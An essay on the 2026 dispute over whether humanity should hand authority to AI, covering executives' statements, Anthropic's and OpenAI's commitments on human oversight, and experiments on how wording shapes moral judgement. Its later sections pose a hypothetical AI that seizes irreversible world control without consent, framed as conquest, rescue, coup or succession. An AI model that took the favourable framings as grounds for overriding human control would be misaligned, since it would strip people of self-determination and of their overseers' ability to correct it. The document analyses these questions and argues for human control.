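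In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humans should keep the final say. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, and asks how most of humanity would have consented to this. Alexander's proposal could have excellent results, but the word "people" obscures a procedural problem, which is that whoever tested the AI's alignment would be deciding for everyone.

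Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take over most important decisions a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience in October that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

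On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees hold this view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

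Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI once it was better at them, but that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AIs distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans.

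Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek article (Castro, 2026), reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the issue to old arguments for autocracy, saying that a central authority's greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He was clearly rejecting the view that good results are enough. Axios stood by its report.

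Amodei also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he called the first "a terrible idea" and had mixed views on the second. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought society might need to limit how independently AIs build their successors, and to slow some uses of AI while people adapted to losing jobs.

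The distinction is clear for cars and drugs but less clear for tasks that are part of governing. Suppose a health ministry uses an AI to decide which of 10,000 patients will get a scarce medicine. If the ministry sets the rules and patients can appeal to an official who understands the decision and can reverse it, the AI is completing a task. If officials approve every recommendation because they cannot follow the reasoning, the AI is making policy, although nobody voted to give it power. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who similarly fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science.

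Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. The rivals agree with him in public, and Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's denial that he supports a handover matches his other public statements, but argues that no company has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent AIs except not building them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. The companies' documents show what they have promised, though nobody can settle what Amodei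 privately believes.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the AI to think and behave. It tells Claude to refuse, as a soldier or official might, to help any person or group gain extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained the power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether others can still contest or undo it, and whether they used it openly. Anthropic also writes that giving AIs irrevocable high-stakes power would be a much bigger step than letting them work more independently, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible.

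These tests are close to the procedural standard, and their concern with whether power can be undone also fits Pettit's standard. They are hard to enforce because Anthropic writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and can revise it. Under the constitution, Claude should also not use deception or sabotage to resist retraining or shutdown, in case its own values are bad. If Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive. A plotter would then lose Claude's help but might be able to train a more obedient model. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so it would not necessarily apply to a specialised one.

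Outsiders have little control over who sits on Anthropic's board. Mills reports that the company went public in November 2026, so outside investors can now buy its shares. But a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees select their own successors.

This arrangement is lawful and public, and investors can refuse to buy. It may also protect safety work from shareholders who want quick profits. But most of the people who would live with a dominant AI are not Anthropic investors, and they have no vote in the trust. Bostrom hopes people around the world could gain influence by buying shares, but Anthropic's shareholders do not choose most of its board. Outsiders would have to rely on governments to hold the company to account.

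OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

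Such a limit could do more for non-domination than any voting rule, because it would stop an AI from becoming powerful enough to rule. But as Constantin notes, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. It says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but gives no procedure for doing so. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause was voluntary, so everyone else still depended on OpenAI's willingness to continue it.

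## Do these framings change what people judge?

In the dispute over human control of AI, people used different words for what might be the same event. "Handover" suggests an orderly, voluntary transfer, "surrender" suggests defeat in war, and "takeover" suggests theft. Nobody knows how much these words affect moral judgement, because no published experiment appears to have described the same fast takeoff, or the same singleton, in different moral terms and compared people's verdicts. The nearest experiments are about arms races, extinction and everyday harms from AI. Psychologists have studied framing in other subjects for decades, with mixed results.

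### Arms races and crises

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on arms-race messages as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes the design. (GovAI is a research centre that studies the governance of AI.) Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the other three each read a short news article:

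- The first article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. They also said whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

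Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed anyone's answers. The chapter reports that it reduced support for military investment by 27% but doesn't explain what the percentage measures. In its summary of the survey, GovAI calls the decrease slight. The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war but had no clear effect, so it is hard to attribute the Musk article's effect to the warning alone. The speaker or the exact wording may have mattered as much.

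The experiment also can't show the effect of calling the situation an arms race, because the comparison group read that phrase too. Answers to the questions about racing and cooperating were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so people don't necessarily see the two as opposites.

A forum post, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, describes a pilot experiment with a scenario closer to a fast takeoff. Its 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. China would give the AI control of its armed forces within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of these participants authorised the strike.

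Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next hundred years. People who had read about the crisis gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher. For example, they put the chance of a robust mutual pause in AI development at 19%, while the other group put it at 13%. The combined p-value was 0.040, so if the scenario had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in 25.

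This is weak evidence, since a few unusual people could account for the difference between groups of about 21. In two other experiments, with about 40 people each, similar exercises had no significant effect on support for cooperation. People can also expect a treaty without thinking it would be right.

None of these experiments tests Hanson's claim that talk of war can cause one, because that depends on how rivals respond. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Testing this would require evidence about Chinese leaders, which a survey of the American public can't provide.

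Surveys can still show what people want before anyone tries to persuade them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared policies whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. People tended to prefer public regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international to national regulation. Those preferences fit an international project better than a national lead, but people who prefer international rules may still reject a singleton.

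### Stories about extinction

Some critics think stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read no headlines.

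The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These increases are about 6–7% of the scale's range. Participants still thought immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, were more likely than existential ones.

One result suggested distraction: in the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. The experiments give no consistent support to the distraction claim, though a small effect remains possible. They measured beliefs about what AI might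 do, and the headlines described different dangers, so they don't show what happens when the same danger gets a different name.

A message can also change people's beliefs without making them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which might mobilise the public to demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that a fast takeoff seems unrealistic to people because they avoid thinking about their own deaths and underestimate exponential growth. The ranking does not show whether this explanation is right. It may help campaigners choose a subject, but it does not measure how serious each danger is, since people can ignore a real danger.

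Researchers have tested metaphors for AI on a larger scale, though for a different purpose. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023, in which all the messages were about AI and bias. In separate interviews, people discussed comparisons between AI and an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game. Similar methods could compare "conquest" with "succession", but these experiments did not.

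### What a change of wording can do

In the classic demonstration of framing, published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option.

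Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, 50 percentage points fewer than in the first group. Someone deciding whether to build a dangerous AI could hear the same risk described as a 90% chance that humanity survives or a 10% chance that it does not.

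Irrationality may not fully explain this result. The psychologist David Mandel found in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Someone who reads it that way has a good reason to prefer the certain option, because it might save more than 200. The wording led these people to assume an extra fact, and words such as "conquest" and "rescue" could do the same.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) sometimes changed only one word, rather than a whole description as Tversky and Kahneman had. Participants read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. In the one-word version, crime was either "a beast ravaging the city" or "a virus". About 71% of those who read "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". When asked what had influenced them most, people usually pointed to the crime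 statistics, which were the same in both reports.

Two further experiments suggested how the metaphor worked. When participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, the word made no difference, so it had to describe crime to have an effect. In another version, participants chose what they would investigate next, such as schools or prisons. The metaphor affected their choice if it came at the beginning of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret the information that follows.

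Later researchers could not always reproduce the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that included a report with no metaphor. They found no difference between the versions, though reading any version made people favour enforcement more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, but that metaphors still influenced it. The effect seems to depend on the exact wording and on what people already think. Calling a takeoff a "conquest" may therefore not move opinion by 17 points, or at all.

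War metaphors for other problems have had similarly uneven effects. In *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*, Panzeri and colleagues (2021) found that describing the pandemic as a war did not by itself make people more willing to accept warlike claims about it. According to *Exploring pandemic metaphors in educational contexts*, people's politics and sources of information mattered more. That article also cites earlier work suggesting that war metaphors can discourage people through fear but may also encourage them to take precautions.

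Research on climate change offers a useful comparison. Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau reported in 2017 that Americans who read about a war against climate change saw the problem as more urgent, and were more willing to save energy, than those who read about a race against it. Even if a war metaphor encourages useful effort against carbon emissions, it could be dangerous when the enemy is another country, which, unlike the climate, can be invaded or arm itself in response.

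### How an analogy reaches policy

A phrase can affect policy without changing average public opinion, since a few officials may decide what kind of problem AI is. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, the legal researcher Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which analogies can matter. They can influence what inventors build, what academics study, which problems regulators take up, how policymakers debate them, and how legislatures and courts respond.

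Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* notes that officials who think of AI as a "critical strategic asset" may want to keep it from rivals, while those who think of it as a "generally enabling technology" may want it to spread. Other terms for AI include "our creation" and "agent". Maas regards none of these terms as strictly right or wrong, but he wants policymakers to choose among them deliberately.

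Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how talk of "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. These ideas, along with the belief that AGI was imminent, supported a strategy of slowing China down by restricting its access to chips.

This history shows that the ideas spread, but it cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the beliefs. An official who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would have a reason to restrict chips almost regardless of what that outcome was called. The same problem affects *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which analyses 25 American statements from government agencies, technical organisations and the media. Some of the statements described AI as a threat from particular adversaries, which helped to justify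 extraordinary measures, while others described it as a risk to manage through ordinary regulation. Officials who already want extraordinary measures may choose the language of threats because it helps their case.

### One event described in four ways

The lack of direct experiments doesn't prevent people from checking their own reactions. Suppose an AI gains control of the world within a month. It kills nobody and asks nobody for permission. Living standards rise, and no one can ever reverse the change. Four newspapers might report this as follows:

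- **Conquest:** "An AI has conquered the world, and humanity will never be free again."
- **Rescue:** "An AI has rescued humanity from poverty without losing a single life."
- **Coup:** "An AI has seized power from every government on Earth without a vote."
- **Succession:** "Humanity's creation has peacefully inherited the world."

The next table separates the facts of the case from what a reader might add.

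| Description | Facts that stand out | Facts that are easy to overlook | Assumptions without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Nobody agreed, and people cannot undo it | Nobody died, and people are richer | The AI was hostile, threatened violence and will exploit people |
| Rescue | Nobody died, and people are richer | Nobody agreed, and people cannot undo it | People were in grave danger, and nothing milder would have helped |
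| Coup | Nobody agreed, and it took only a month | People are richer, and they cannot undo it | Human plotters were involved, and the old governments had a right to rule |
| Succession | Control passed without bloodshed, and permanently | Nobody agreed, and it took only a month | The AI had a right to inherit, and humans were ready to step aside |

The word "conquest" may lead people to picture Cortés and a ruined city, although the AI in this case has killed nobody. The word could still be accurate. Germany took over Austria in 1938 without a battle, but its army was already crossing the border. The AI's action would be a conquest in this sense if people gave way because it threatened them.

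The newspaper that chose "rescue" would need to show something different, that people were in danger beforehand. Higher living standards show only that they gained something. A stranger who pulls someone out of a river has rescued them, but one who takes over their bank account and doubles the balance has not. If a nuclear war had been about to begin and only the AI could have stopped it, "rescue" would be a much better description. Even then, ending the danger would not explain why the AI had to keep control forever.

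"Coup" draws attention to how the AI gained power, but people may also assume that the governments it removed were legitimate, which is true of only some of them. Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship in 1974, and free elections followed a year later, so an ordinary coup can lead to a more legitimate government. The comparison also makes the change seem less permanent than it is, because people can sometimes overthrow the leaders of a coup.

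"Succession" suggests an heir taking over under an existing rule, but in this case there was no such rule and the previous owners are still alive. The word would fit better if people had agreed on a date and conditions for the transfer.

A plain list of facts can also mislead people, because its writer chooses what to include. The one above leaves out whether the AI has feelings, what it will want in a century, and whether people may criticise it. Readers who disagree about the case may have made different assumptions about these points.

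### Bias or a neglected fact

If someone changes their verdict when an event is described with a different word, the change is a sign of bias if they had the same facts in mind both times. It can be an improvement if the new word draws their attention to a true and relevant fact they had missed. For example, someone might approve of a "rescue", then object when they read about the same event as a "coup" and realise that nobody had agreed to it. If they still object when they read "rescue" again, they have learned something from the second description. If their verdict changes every time the word does, they are responding to the words.

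Asking people for their reasons would not be enough to distinguish these cases, because participants in the crime experiments did not notice the metaphor's influence. A better test would assign descriptions at random and then give everyone the same full list of facts. The list would have to state anything the descriptions left unclear, such as whether the AI made threats and whether people had been in danger.

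Suppose at first 40% of people who read about a rescue think the AI acted wrongly, compared with 70% of those who read about a coup. Their answers after reading the list would help explain the difference.

| Rescue group, after the list | Coup group, after the list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 70% | The rescue group had overlooked something, such as the lack of consent |
| 40% | 41% | The coup group had assumed something false, such as that people had died |
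| 55% | 55% | Both groups had missed or assumed something |
| 40% | 70% | The words still affect people who know the same facts |

The last result could also occur because people dislike changing an answer they have just given. A fifth group should therefore read only the list, without any of the four words. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in any two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each. All five groups would require about 1,950 people, fewer than a fifth of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

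Pollsters often describe a change in the facts as a change in framing. In a Gallup survey, 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. People who changed their minds were responding to a different situation, though they may have been wrong about what would make them safer.

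The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, calls this "the same ban, two framings". But the voters were choosing between different pairs of options, and someone could consistently prefer a ban to an unregulated data centre and a regulated data centre to a ban.

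Another useful check is to change who takes control. Someone who accepts the AI's "succession" can imagine that ten company executives gained the same power in the same month, with the same benefits and no way to reverse it. If that seems wrong, the person should be able to name a relevant difference, such as a reason to expect the executives to be more selfish. Someone who would trust the executives but not the AI should also be able to name a relevant difference.

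Even if every group gave the same verdict under every description, they could all be making the same mistake. People who have never thought about living at someone else's mercy might see living standards rising and find nothing wrong, whichever description they read.
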